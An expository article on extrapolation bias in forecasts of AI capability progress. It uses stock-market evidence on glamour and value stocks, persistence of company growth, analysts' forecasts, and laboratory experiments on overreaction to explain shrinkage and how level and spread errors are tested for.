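# Extrapolation Bias in Forecasts of Which AI Capabilities Will Keep Advancing

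## What extrapolation bias is and how to detect it

Extrapolation bias is the tendency to expect differences in past growth to last longer than they do. Economists know it best from the stock market, where some suspect investors of overpaying for glamour stocks, whose high prices usually follow a run of fast growth. The bias may also affect judgements about artificial intelligence. In a given year, some AI abilities improve quickly while others barely improve, and anyone who regulates AI systems, invests in them or builds products on them has to guess which abilities will keep advancing.

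Researchers track this progress separately for each capability area, or kind of task, such as coding, mathematics or operating a computer through its screen. Within an area, they compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from real software projects, and a system's score is the percentage it solves.

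In a made-up example, the best coding score rose by 40 percentage points over the past year and the best computer-use score rose by 10. A forecaster must predict how much each will rise over the next year. She could repeat last year's gains, or she could treat the difference between the areas as an accident and predict the average, 25 points, for both. The right answer usually lies somewhere in between, but it is hard to know where.

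### Persistence and shrinkage

A 40-point gain in coding reflects both lasting and temporary causes. AI companies may have found a training method that will keep working well for code, and they may also have put unusual effort into one benchmark for one year. Persistence is the share of the difference between a capability's growth and the average that carries over to the next period, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Growth in coding is 15 points above average, and growth in computer use is 15 points below.

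With a figure for persistence in hand, the forecaster can apply a short rule:

forecast = average rate + persistence × (past rate − average rate)

In shrinkage, the forecaster starts from the area's past rate and moves her forecast towards the average rate. The lower the persistence, the further she moves it. If the true persistence is 0.3, she should expect 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 29.5 points for coding and 25 − 0.3 × 15 = 20.5 for computer use.

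In these terms, extrapolation bias is forecasting with a persistence higher than the true one. If the forecaster assumes a persistence of 0.8, she predicts 37 points for coding and 13 for computer use. Both forecasts lean towards the average, so she has allowed for luck, but not enough.

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) argues that the weaker the evidence, the closer together a set of forecasts should be. Predictions should be the same in every case if the evidence is worthless, and should vary as much as the outcomes only if it is perfect. People tend to ignore this even when they know how weak their evidence is. In one example, assessors on the Israeli army's officer selection board watched candidates for several days and then predicted each successful candidate's final grade at officer school. They knew from earlier research that such predictions had a correlation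 of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with actual grades, so most of their predictions should have been near the middle. Yet across more than two hundred cases, the predicted grades varied as widely as the actual ones, except that the assessors predicted too few failures.

Researchers measure the bias by comparing the persistence that people's forecasts imply with the true persistence of the series. This is easier in a laboratory, where they can set the true persistence themselves. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, showed participants 40 past values of a random series, asked them to forecast the next ones as new values came in, and calculated the persistence their forecasts implied. The implied persistence was close to 1 when the true persistence was 1, and it fell only to 0.4 as the true persistence fell to 0. Not knowing the true persistence does not fully explain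 such results. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, told participants exactly how the computer generated the series, including its persistence, and most of them still overestimated the persistence.

An AI forecaster can't directly observe the true persistence of progress in coding. She has to infer it from what happens later, which is complicated because the whole field can speed up or slow down at the same time.

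### Level error and spread error

In the two-area example, suppose the whole field speeds up the following year, so that the average gain is 45 points instead of 25, while true persistence stays at 0.3. Coding then gains 45 + 0.3 × 15 = 49.5 points, and computer use gains 45 − 0.3 × 15 = 40.5.

| | Coding | Computer use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain last year | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Forecast, assuming persistence of 0.8 | 37 | 13 | 24 |
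| Gain that followed | 49.5 | 40.5 | 9 |
| Outcome minus forecast | 12.5 | 27.5 | |

Both forecasts were too low, by an average of 20 points. This is level error, which means forecasting progress that is too slow in all areas or too fast in all of them. The forecaster also expected coding to beat computer use by 24 points, but the actual gap was 9. This is spread error, where the forecast gap between fast and slow areas differs from the actual gap. Extrapolation bias makes the forecast gap too wide.

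The two errors have separate causes, which a little algebra brings out. Write *m* for last year's average gain, *M* for the new average, *g* for an area's own gain last year, *p* for true persistence and *q* for the persistence that the forecaster assumes. Leaving luck aside, the forecast is *m* + *q*(*g* − *m*) and the outcome is *M* + *p*(*g* − *m*). Subtracting one from the other gives

outcome − forecast = (*M* − *m*) + (*p* − *q*)(*g* − *m*)

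The first bracket is the level error, which is 45 − 25 = 20 for every area. The rest of the error depends on how unusual the area's past growth was. With *p* − *q* = −0.5, the total error is 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 for coding and 20 + 7.5 = 27.5 for computer use, as in the table.

A forecaster who had the correct persistence but did not anticipate the speed-up would have predicted 29.5 and 20.5, missing by 20 points in each area. The biased forecaster missed by 12.5 and 27.5, which also averages 20, so ranking the two by average miss would produce a tie.

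Which error matters more depends on the decision. A government preparing for AI in general cares mostly about the level, while a company choosing between a coding product and a computer-use product cares about the spread. The biased forecast is a poor guide for that company even if its level is exactly right.

### Why a record of underestimating AI does not settle the matter

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. In forecasts he began making in August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a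 benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

AI forecasters may well have the opposite problem when they predict the pace of the field as a whole: they extrapolate too little. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to the older, slower trend, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, which made his cautious forecasts less accurate.

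But he was pulling the pace of the whole field towards its own history, whereas shrinkage as defined above pulls one area towards the other areas. These two kinds of caution rest on different facts, since the field's overall speed could persist almost completely while its leading and lagging areas swap places every year. In the imaginary example, the forecaster underestimated everything and still showed extrapolation bias.

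A record of overestimates would not prove the bias either. If the field had slowed to an average gain of 10 points, coding would have gained 14.5 and computer use 5.5, and the same forecasts of 37 and 13 would have been too high by 22.5 and 7.5. The forecast gap between the two areas would again have been 15 points too wide. The pattern across areas stays constant. When a field speeds up, a forecaster with this bias underestimates the previously slow areas most, and when it slows down, she overestimates the previously fast areas most.

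### What evidence would show the bias

To detect extrapolation bias, a researcher can collect forecasts for several capability areas, score them once the outcomes are known, and compare the errors with how fast each area had been growing before the forecasts were made. If the errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, fall steadily as past growth rises, the forecasters assumed too much persistence. In the example, the slope is −0.5, which is the true persistence minus the assumed persistence. A flat line would mean they had the persistence right, even if all their forecasts were too high or too low by the same amount, and a rising line would mean they assumed too little.

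Economists already run a similar test. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, some going back to 1989, with predictions of economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment. They checked whether forecast errors depended on the previous survey's forecast and on the latest revision to it. At every horizon, from the current year to ten years out, unusually high forecasts turned out too high and unusually low ones too low. They call this pattern over-extremity, and it is a form of spread error.

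They rescaled each country's figures against its own past to remove any constant bias in one direction, a step worth copying. They illustrate the danger of such a bias with American short-term interest rates, which forecasters expected to go higher than they did for most of the years from 1981 to 2019. An analyst could mistake this error for slowness to respond to news, when the forecasters may have been wrong about the normal level of rates. The parallel with AI is close, except that the mistake would be about the normal speed of progress.

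Their test checks whether errors depend on the forecast itself, but such errors can have many sources. For example, a forecaster who expects great progress in mathematics because of a rumour will make a forecast that is too extreme without extrapolating. The test needed here is whether errors are linked to *past growth*, because only that link points to extrapolation.

Extrapolation bias should also produce errors at both ends of the range, and researchers need to check each end separately. Barmpoutis (2014), in *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts*, studied financial analysts' long-term forecasts for companies. If analysts extrapolate, they should be too rosy about growth firms (roughly, the glamour stocks) and too gloomy about value firms, whose shares are cheap. He found larger errors for growth firms, as the hypothesis predicts, but in many cases the forecasts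 for value firms were not so gloomy. He also found that expectations for all kinds of firms rose and fell together, a pattern that a shared level error would produce.

For AI, the closest thing to the required data is a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people forecast year-end scores on five benchmarks. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and about 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified. A single wrong guess about the overall speed of progress cannot explain errors in opposite directions, so forecasters also misjudged how progress would differ between benchmarks. It is unclear whether extrapolation caused these errors, because Epoch AI gives each benchmark's starting score but not how fast that score had been rising.

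Five benchmarks are also very few, so a surprise in one area can change the slope of the line. One such surprise came while this survey was open, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Some respondents had already submitted their forecasts, and others knew the new score when they answered. A test for extrapolation would have to score the two groups separately because they had seen different past results.

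Good forecasts should vary less than outcomes do, because every year brings surprises that nobody could have foreseen, and these widen the range of outcomes. It is therefore wrong to test for bias by checking whether the two ranges match. The Israeli assessors' predictions varied almost exactly as much as the real grades, when they should have varied less.

Choosing the areas in advance also matters, because afterward people remember the ones that boomed or fizzled. The unit of measurement matters too. Benchmark points lose their meaning near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise, and Todd notes that on a steady exponential trend a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can therefore look biased when progress is measured in points but not when it is measured in doublings.

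*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of artificial general intelligence forecasting and recommends forecasting tournaments on nearer milestones. A second round of the AI Digest survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, closed on 25 January 2026. For any benchmark in both rounds, the 2025 gains provide the record of earlier growth that the first round lacked.

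## Glamour stocks and the persistence of company growth

The stock market provides data that AI forecasting lacks. It has thousands of companies with decades of accounts, and each company's stock price partly reflects how fast investors expect it to grow. Economists have used these records to study whether fast-growing companies keep outgrowing the rest, and whether investors expect too much of them. Accounts alone can show how long growth lasts, but expectations are harder to measure because researchers usually have to infer them from prices, which also depend on other things.

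### Sorting shares by price and past growth

By the early 1990s many researchers had found that cheap shares earned higher returns than expensive ones. In *Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) suspected that extrapolation was the reason. They argued that some investors bid up companies that have done well and dump companies that have done badly, so glamour stocks become too expensive and value stocks too cheap.

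To test this they needed a measure of expected growth, and they took it from a standard valuation rule known as Gordon's formula:

price = next year's dividend / (*r* − *g*)

Here *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the yearly growth they expect. If two companies pay the same dividend and investors require the same return from both, the company with the higher price must have the higher expected growth. The same reasoning works for cash flow (earnings plus depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines) if companies pay out similar shares of it. Investors therefore expect a company with little cash flow relative to its price to grow quickly.

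They measured past growth by sales, which vary less than profits. They ranked every company by its sales growth in each of the previous five years and averaged the ranks, giving the latest year five times the weight of the earliest.

"Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk" sorted the shares on the New York and American stock exchanges into groups at the end of each April from 1968 to 1989, then tracked each group's returns for up to five years, with equal money in each share. The tenth of shares with the lowest cash flow relative to price averaged 9.1% a year, and the tenth with the highest averaged 20.1%. The gap was smaller when shares were sorted by past sales growth alone, with the fastest growers returning 12.7% and the slowest 19.5%.

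Sorting stocks on one measure groups different kinds of company together. A share can look expensive because one bad year has cut the company's cash flow and investors expect a recovery, not because they are extrapolating a good record. So Lakonishok and his co-authors combined two measures, defining glamour stocks as those in the top 30% for past sales growth and the bottom 30% for cash flow relative to price, and value stocks as the reverse. Glamour stocks returned 11.4% a year and value stocks 22.1%. Over five years, $100 grew to about $171 in the glamour group and $271 in the value group.

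Expensive shares without a record of fast sales growth returned 16.2% a year, so expensive shares did worst when the high price followed a run of success, as the extrapolation account predicts. Company size explains only a little of the gap between glamour and value. Small companies tend to earn higher returns, and value companies were smaller on average, but the gap was still 8.7 percentage points a year when measured against companies of similar size. It was the same among the largest half of companies.

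### What happened to the growth gap

Returns are only indirect evidence of a forecasting mistake. Comparing growth before and after the sorting date is more direct. The table gives the glamour group's yearly growth minus the value group's, in percentage points, using figures that Lakonishok and colleagues report.

| Period | Sales | Cash flow | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before sorting | 9.9 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
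| Five years after sorting | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| From the second to the fifth year after | 4.4 | 0.7 | −6.3 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough persistence of 0.64 for sales, 0.45 for cash flow and 0.05 for earnings. These ratios are not pure measures of how well past growth predicts future growth, because the sorting also used price, which reflects whatever else investors knew. Glamour companies did grow faster for a year or two, which at first confirmed the expectations of investors who backed them, but then most of the advantage in cash flow disappeared.

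Prices at the sorting date made sense only if the advantage lasted much longer. A dollar invested in value stocks bought a claim on 27.9 cents of yearly cash flow, while a dollar in glamour stocks bought 8.0 cents. Over the previous five years, glamour cash flow had grown by 21.0% a year and value cash flow by 7.8%. If both rates had continued, the glamour investor would have caught up after *n* years, where

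8.0 × 1.210ⁿ = 27.9 × 1.078ⁿ

This gives *n* of about 11. Even then, her yearly cash flow would only have caught up, after a decade of receiving less. The actual figures after five years were 13.6 and 36.0 cents. At the growth rates of the later years, they would have reached 21.4 and 54.9 cents after ten years.

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in a draft of *Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk*, had gone further and estimated the growth that prices implied. They treated all cash flow as if it went to shareholders, so the gap in expected growth was the gap between 27.9 and 8.0 cents, or 19.9 points a year. On that reading, investors expected the leaders to pull away faster than before, since the past gap was 15.8 points by the draft's figures. The gap that followed was 2.7 points.

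The published version dropped the calculation because the formula's assumptions, such as a constant growth rate, are so restrictive. That caution was justified, because companies pay out only part of their cash flow. Dividends per dollar invested were 3.9 cents for value stocks and 1.4 cents for glamour stocks, and using them in the formula instead of cash flow shrinks the implied growth gap from 19.9 points a year to 2.5. The formula requires that gap to last forever, though, and the actual gap in cash flow growth fell to 0.7 points within a few years. Both versions therefore imply that investors expected too much growth from glamour stocks relative to value stocks, but the error is much smaller with dividends.

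### The test for runs of growth

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, counted how many individual companies kept up their pace of growth, which two group averages cannot show. Their data cover companies listed on the main US exchanges from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. They tracked sales, operating income before depreciation, and earnings (income before one-off items), all per share.

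They counted a company as having a five-year run if its growth beat the median in each of five consecutive years. Half of companies beat the median each year, so if growth in one year had no bearing on growth in the next, the chance of a five-year run would be 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If more than 3.1% of companies had such runs, that would mean growth persists.

| Companies beating the median every year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
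|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 16.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income | 13.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Earnings | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

In an average five-year window, 59 companies would be expected to have a run in sales by chance, and the same number in earnings. In fact, 118 had a run in sales and 57 had one in earnings.

Investors usually come across a company after its run of growth has started, so Chan and his co-authors also measured how often such runs continued. Among companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for three years in a row, 58.9% beat it again in the fourth year, and after five such years 63.3% beat it again. For earnings growth, the corresponding figures were 48.3% and 51.9%. On average, 222 companies had beaten the median for earnings growth three years in a row and survived the next three years. Of these, 28 beat it in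 all three of those later years, about the 12.5% expected by chance.

A five-year run is a strict standard, since a good company might have one bad year. With one miss allowed in six years, 15.6% of companies qualified on sales and 9.9% on earnings, against 9.4% expected by chance.

Most people would expect technology companies to be the exceptions. Chan and colleagues compared computer, software, electrical, communications and pharmaceutical companies with the median for all companies. In this technology group, 8.5% had above-median growth in sales five years in a row, and 4.1% did so in earnings. The earnings figure amounts to 14 companies out of 331, when about 10 would be expected by chance. It probably overstates persistence, too. The median included slow-growing businesses such as utilities, so part of the technology companies' success reflects a fast-growing sector rather than lasting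 leads within it.

The runs test records only whether a company beat the median, not by how much, and yearly earnings are so erratic that the test could miss a small lasting advantage. A second test, which used the growth rates themselves, suggests that any such advantage is small. Chan and his co-authors tried to predict five-year growth from nine facts known in advance, including past sales growth, share prices and analysts' forecasts. Together these accounted for about 12% of the variation in sales growth and only about 3% of the variation in earnings growth. One of the few useful predictors was research spending. Companies that spent 10% of their sales on research and development later increased their earnings about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than companies that spent nothing.

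Persistence in earnings growth was close to zero, so under the shrinkage rule the best simple forecast for a company's long-run earnings growth was the average for all companies, whatever its record. For sales growth, the best forecast was somewhere between the average and the company's own past growth.

### Why sales growth lasts longer than profit growth

Customers change their habits slowly, so a shift in demand towards a company's products can raise its sales for years. Managers can also keep sales rising by opening shops, entering new markets, offering easier credit or cutting prices. Several of these methods cost money. A company that cuts prices to grow sells more but earns less on each sale, and some managers pursue size whether or not it is profitable.

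High profits also attract competitors, who copy the product, undercut the price and bid for the same staff, which shrinks the extra profit. When some companies leave an unprofitable market, those that remain can charge more. Both effects pull profit growth towards the average. Chan and colleagues point to the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose sales soared while their losses mounted.

This explanation limits how far the stock market evidence applies to AI. Competition can erode a company's profits but not an AI system's ability to write code. If progress in an AI capability falls back towards the average, something else must be the cause, and the degree of persistence may be quite different. Even among companies, persistence depended on the measure, with the same firms showing clear persistence in sales growth and almost none in earnings growth.

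### Companies that disappear

Survivorship bias makes the count of runs of above-median growth too high. A company that closes or is bought after three years can't have a five-year run. Of the roughly 2,900 companies in an average starting year, about 1,900 were still there five years later and fewer than 1,300 after ten. The companies that last tend to be the better ones, but the yearly median also includes those about to disappear, so survivors can beat it more easily.

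To measure the effect of survivorship bias, Chan and his co-authors compared companies that lasted the full ten years with companies that lasted at least five but not ten. Five-year runs in earnings occurred in 3.4% of the long-lived group and 2.3% of the others. Among technology companies, whose fortunes vary more, the figures were 5.2% and 3.2%. The bias therefore strengthens the main finding, because earnings runs were no more common than expected by chance even though the bias raised their frequency.

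The bias is a bigger problem for companies with poor records. Among those that had fallen below the median for earnings growth three years in a row, 15.3% of the survivors beat it for the next three years, against 12.5% expected by chance. Some of the worst performers had gone out of business and dropped out of the count, so this difference doesn't show that laggards overtake leaders. The safe conclusion is only that a bad record did not predict continued bad growth among the companies that survived. A history of AI benchmarks could be distorted in the same way if it covered only those that developers still report.

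Losses are a further problem, because a growth rate calculated from negative earnings is meaningless, and 29% of companies lost money in an average year. For the runs test, Chan and his co-authors ranked these companies by the change in their earnings relative to their share price, then gave each one the growth rate of a profitable company at the same rank.

### What a price of 100 times earnings requires

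If long runs of profit growth are rare, investors who pay a very high share price are betting on a rare event. In Chan and his co-authors' data, companies priced at 100 times their forecast earnings made up about 12% of the value of the US market at the end of 1999.

Suppose a share costs $100, and the company earns $1 per share and pays no dividends. The buyer wants a return of 10% a year. In ten years the company will have matured, and investors will pay a more ordinary 20 times earnings.

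1. After ten years the share must be worth $100 × 1.10¹⁰, or about $259.
2. At 20 times earnings, a price of $259 requires earnings of about $12.97 per share.
3. Growing from $1 to $12.97 in ten years takes 29.2% growth a year.

An investor content with no return at all would still need earnings to rise fivefold, or about 17.5% a year.

Few companies manage this. Over ten-year periods from 1951 to 1998, the median company increased its earnings by 9.7% a year. The company at the 75th percentile (faster than three quarters of the others) managed 14.7%, and the one at the 90th managed 20.4%. A rate of 29.2% is at about the 95th percentile. These figures overstate company growth, because they assume that shareholders reinvested all dividends and they leave out companies that did not last ten years. If a company's earnings grew at the 75th-percentile rate, its price would take 38 years to fall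 from 100 to 20 times earnings while still giving the buyer 10% a year. The same arithmetic applies to any highly priced company, including those in AI.

About one surviving company in twenty did reach the required rate, so a price of 100 times earnings could be right for a particular company, but investors showed little skill at choosing such companies in advance. Chan and colleagues examined the tenth of companies whose earnings grew fastest over five years, at a median rate of 41.7% a year. These shares were cheaper than average before the surge, relative to book value (assets minus debts, as recorded in the company's accounts), and expensive afterwards. Companies with a five-year run of above-median earnings growth started with fairly ordinary valuations and ended with the highest of any group, by which time their past growth was no longer a guide to their future growth. Prices were much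 more closely related to past growth than to future growth.

### Analysts' long-term forecasts

Professional analysts publish growth forecasts, so researchers do not have to infer expectations from stock prices. Chan and his co-authors took analysts' three-to-five-year earnings growth forecasts from 1982 to 1998, sorted companies into five groups from the lowest forecast to the highest, and compared each group's median forecast with its median growth over the next five years.

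| Yearly earnings growth (%) | Lowest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 6.0 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 22.4 |
| Growth that followed | 2.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Outcome minus forecast | −4.0 | −3.7 | −5.8 | −7.1 | −12.9 |

The forecasts show both level error and spread error. All five were too high, and the analysts expected a gap of 16.4 points between the top and bottom groups when the actual gap was 7.5. Even 7.5 overstates the gap, because 38% of the top-group companies that survived the first year had disappeared by the fifth, compared with 23% in the middle group.

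Analysts did better over short periods. In the year after the forecast, earnings in the five groups grew by 5.1%, 9.5%, 10.1%, 12.0% and 18.3%, in the same order as the forecasts and about as widely spread. As with the glamour stocks, the leaders did grow faster at first, and the mistake was expecting this to last. Over five years, the analysts' ranking was hardly more useful than the dividend yield (the yearly dividend as a share of the price), which anyone could look up. Companies that pay out less keep more to invest, and the difference in yields between the top and bottom groups was 5.9 points, not far from the 7.5-point difference in growth.

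These errors are consistent with extrapolation but don't prove it, because the groups are based on forecasts rather than past growth. Financial incentives could also explain the errors. Analysts work for brokerage firms that earn commission when clients trade and fees when companies hire them as bankers, and optimistic forecasts help the firms earn both. In mid-2001, analysts expected long-term growth of about 18% a year from US companies and about 11% from companies of similar size elsewhere, where ties between analysts and bankers were generally thought to be looser. These incentives explain forecasts that were too high overall more easily than they explain the wide spread, unless the pressure was strongest for popular companies.

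### Risk or mistaken expectations

The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argued instead that value stocks earn more because they are riskier, and investors are compensated for bearing that risk. Under Gordon's formula, a share is cheap when *r* − *g* is large, which can mean that investors expect slow growth (a low *g*) or that they demand a high return (a high *r*). This makes the dispute hard to settle with prices. If value stocks are cheap because *r* is high, investors may have forecast growth well.

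Lakonishok and colleagues tested whether value stocks are riskier than glamour stocks. If they are, they should do worse at least some of the time, especially in bad times, when investors can least afford a loss. But the value group beat the glamour group in 19 of 22 years and in every five-year period. In the 25 worst months for the market, value stocks lost 8.6% on average and glamour stocks lost 10.3%. Value stocks did somewhat worse than glamour stocks around the 1980 recession, and about as well or better around the other three recessions in the period.

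Conventional measures of risk did not explain much of the difference in returns either. The beta of value stocks, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, was about 0.1 higher than that of glamour stocks. That could justify at most one percentage point of extra return a year, not the ten or eleven observed. Lakonishok and his co-authors concede that they can't rule out a risk that their tests miss, and 22 years with four recessions is a short record for judging rare disasters. The five-year periods also overlap, so their results are far from independent.

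Another way to separate the two accounts is to look at forecasts instead of prices. *A Test of the Errors-in-Expectations Explanation*, by Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, used 44,536 forecasts of companies' yearly earnings from 1976 to 1997. It sorted companies into fifths by book value relative to share price, then subtracted each company's actual earnings from the median analyst forecast made eight months before the end of the financial year. If investors extrapolate, forecasts should be too high for glamour companies and too low for value companies.

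The result was the opposite. Forecasts were too high for every group, but the excess was 0.26% of the share price for the most glamorous fifth and 1.18% for the cheapest fifth. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 22 years. It also held among the largest companies and when the researchers divided the errors by earnings or sales instead of the share price. As the year went on, analysts cut their forecasts for value companies the most. General optimism among analysts can't explain the difference, because it would have raised all the forecasts alike.

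This result fits poorly with the extrapolation account, but it covers a horizon at which that account predicts little error. Lakonishok and his co-authors found that glamour companies did grow faster for the first year or two, and concluded that investors were wrong about the years after that. Doukas and colleagues report similar results for forecasts two and three years ahead, without giving the figures, but even those forecasts end before the period in which Chan and his co-authors found the largest errors.

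How companies are sorted also matters. Companies with a high book value for their price include many whose profits have recently collapsed. Among the cheapest tenth of companies on this measure, earnings had fallen by 27% a year over the previous five years. Analysts who wrongly expect such a company to recover are not extrapolating its past. Chan and his co-authors' method has the opposite bias. Sorting companies by forecast puts the most overconfident guesses in the top group, which guarantees some disappointment there, whatever made the forecasts too high. Sorting by past growth would avoid both problems.

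La Porta, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found that prices of value stocks rose more than those of glamour stocks in the days around earnings announcements, as if the news had surprised investors. This gap accounted for up to about 30% of the yearly difference in returns. Doukas and his co-authors replied that glamour stocks fall especially hard on bad news, so a few large drops could produce this pattern even if forecasts were equally optimistic for both groups.

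The claim that investors are too pessimistic about value companies looks weakest. Analysts' forecasts for these companies were also too high, and Barmpoutis, described earlier, found little pessimism in long-term forecasts. The evidence that people expect too much of the leaders over several years is stronger. The finding that profit growth doesn't last would stand even if Fama and French were right about risk, because neither side of the dispute depends on growth lasting. For AI, recorded forecasts are better evidence than share prices where they exist, because a share price mixes a forecast of growth with the return that investors demand.

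### Whether the patterns held later

The last years of Chan and his co-authors' data allow a partial check, because many of them fall after the period that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny studied. In the final ten-year window, from 1989 to 1998, five-year runs in sales were more common than before, at 7.8%, but five-year runs in earnings were rarer, at 2.6%. The company at the 98th percentile increased its earnings by 48.8% a year over that window, compared with an average of 33.4% at that percentile across the whole sample, so very fast growth became more common but was no easier to predict from a company's record.

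Researchers also found that value stocks earned more in other countries, including Japan, which makes it less likely that the American result was a fluke of one data set. Doukas and colleagues cite two studies covering 12 and 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. The researchers in both studies interpreted the extra return as a reward for risk.

A high return may not last once it becomes well known, since investors who learn about it will buy the cheap shares and push up their prices. In the draft, Lakonishok and colleagues thought this could happen but might take a long time, because the strategy can need three to five years to pay off and a fund manager who trails the market for that long may lose clients or a job. None of these data sets goes beyond 1998, so they can't show whether value stocks kept their advantage after the research made it famous.

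## When people extrapolate too much and when too little

Investors who overpay for glamour stocks expect unusual growth to last longer than it does. People can also underestimate growth. Early in an epidemic, for example, most people badly underestimate how many will fall ill within a month. Researchers have reproduced both mistakes in experiments, and a forecaster of AI progress can make both at once.

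### Overreaction to the latest value

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, give a fuller account of the experiments described earlier, in which people forecast computer-generated series of known persistence. Each new value followed a simple rule:

next value = persistence × latest value + random shock

The series had a long-run average of zero, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 20. In the main experiment, 207 online participants each played 40 rounds with one series and forecast its next two values in every round. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

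The table gives the implied persistence, which is how much the forecasts rose for each extra point in the latest value.

| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied persistence | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

After a value of 30 in a series with persistence 0.2, the best forecast is 6, but these participants would typically have forecast about 19. They adjusted their forecasts to each series, but not enough, and their error was largest when past values were least useful for forecasting. Company profit growth is one such series, with persistence near zero.

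Participants had enough data to do better. Least squares, a standard statistical method, came close to the true persistence using only the values a participant had already seen. Technical knowledge did not help much either. In a separate experiment with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, those told the general form of the rule made almost the same errors as those told only that the process was stable and random.

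The bias also grew with the forecast horizon. In a series with persistence 0.6, 60% of an unusual value carries over after one step, 8% after five steps and less than 1% after ten. Someone who wrongly believed that persistence was 0.85, but otherwise reasoned correctly, would expect 44% to remain after five steps and 20% after ten. Her error would eventually fade, but the participants' errors did not, so a wrong belief about persistence can't be the whole explanation.

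Afrouzi and his co-authors propose that people use the latest value to judge what is normal for the series. A high value raises their idea of normal, and that mistake affects distant forecasts at least as much as near ones. Their model predicts that people forecasting ten steps ahead in the series with persistence 0.6 will carry over about 45% of an unusual value, as they do when forecasting one step ahead in a series with persistence 0. The model's predictions for two, five and ten steps ahead closely matched the participants' forecasts.

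They tested this explanation by drawing attention away from the latest value. In the standard version of the experiment, each extra point in the latest value made forecasts 0.22 points too high one step ahead and 0.33 points too high two steps ahead. Drawing a red line on the chart at the long-run average cut these errors to 0.08 and 0.11. Making people click on the value from ten rounds earlier cut the one-step error to 0.07 but had a weaker effect on the two-step error. Someone forecasting AI progress could easily do the same as the red line by marking the long-run average rate of progress on their chart before looking at the latest gain.

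### What forecast revisions reveal

Outside the laboratory, researchers can learn something from how forecasters change their minds. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test that relates each forecast error to the latest revision of the forecast:

outcome − latest forecast = *a* + *b* × (latest forecast − previous forecast)

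Both forecasts are for the same outcome. Suppose a forecaster raises her prediction of next year's economic growth from 2% to 3%. If she used the news well, growth after such revisions should average 3%, and *b* is zero. If it averages 3.5%, *b* is +0.5 and she underreacted, raising her forecast too little. If it averages 2.5%, *b* is −0.5 and she overreacted.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to consensus forecasts, which are averages across forecasters, and found mostly positive coefficients. They concluded that forecasters lack full information but use what they have sensibly. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues also applied the test to individual forecasters. They used 22 series of forecasts by American professionals, some going back to 1968, for variables such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates. The consensus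 coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and the individual coefficient was negative in 14. For economic growth before adjusting for inflation, the consensus coefficient was +0.56 and the individual one was −0.22.

A group can underreact while its members overreact if each member sees different news. Suppose growth will be 2% plus the effect of two unrelated pieces of news, each of which adds or subtracts one point. One forecaster sees only the first piece and another sees only the second. Both pieces are good, so growth will be 4%. Each forecaster's news justifies a forecast of 3%, but both overreact and say 3.5%. Their average is still half a point too low, because neither has reacted to the other's news.

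Over many years, the news a forecaster misses will be bad as often as good, so growth will average 3% when she forecasts 3.5%. In this example, *b* is −0.33 for each individual and +0.33 for the consensus. The size of the overreaction is realistic because Bordalo and his co-authors estimate that individuals react to news about 50% more than they should.

Published forecasts of AI are usually group medians. A median that rises too slowly as AI improves is therefore weak evidence that individual forecasters extrapolate too little. To test whether they do, a researcher needs each person's dated forecasts.

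Individuals sometimes underreact. Bordalo and colleagues found clear underreaction in forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. Afrouzi and colleagues found it in analysts' forecasts of next-quarter sales for most companies, though less so where sales growth was less persistent.

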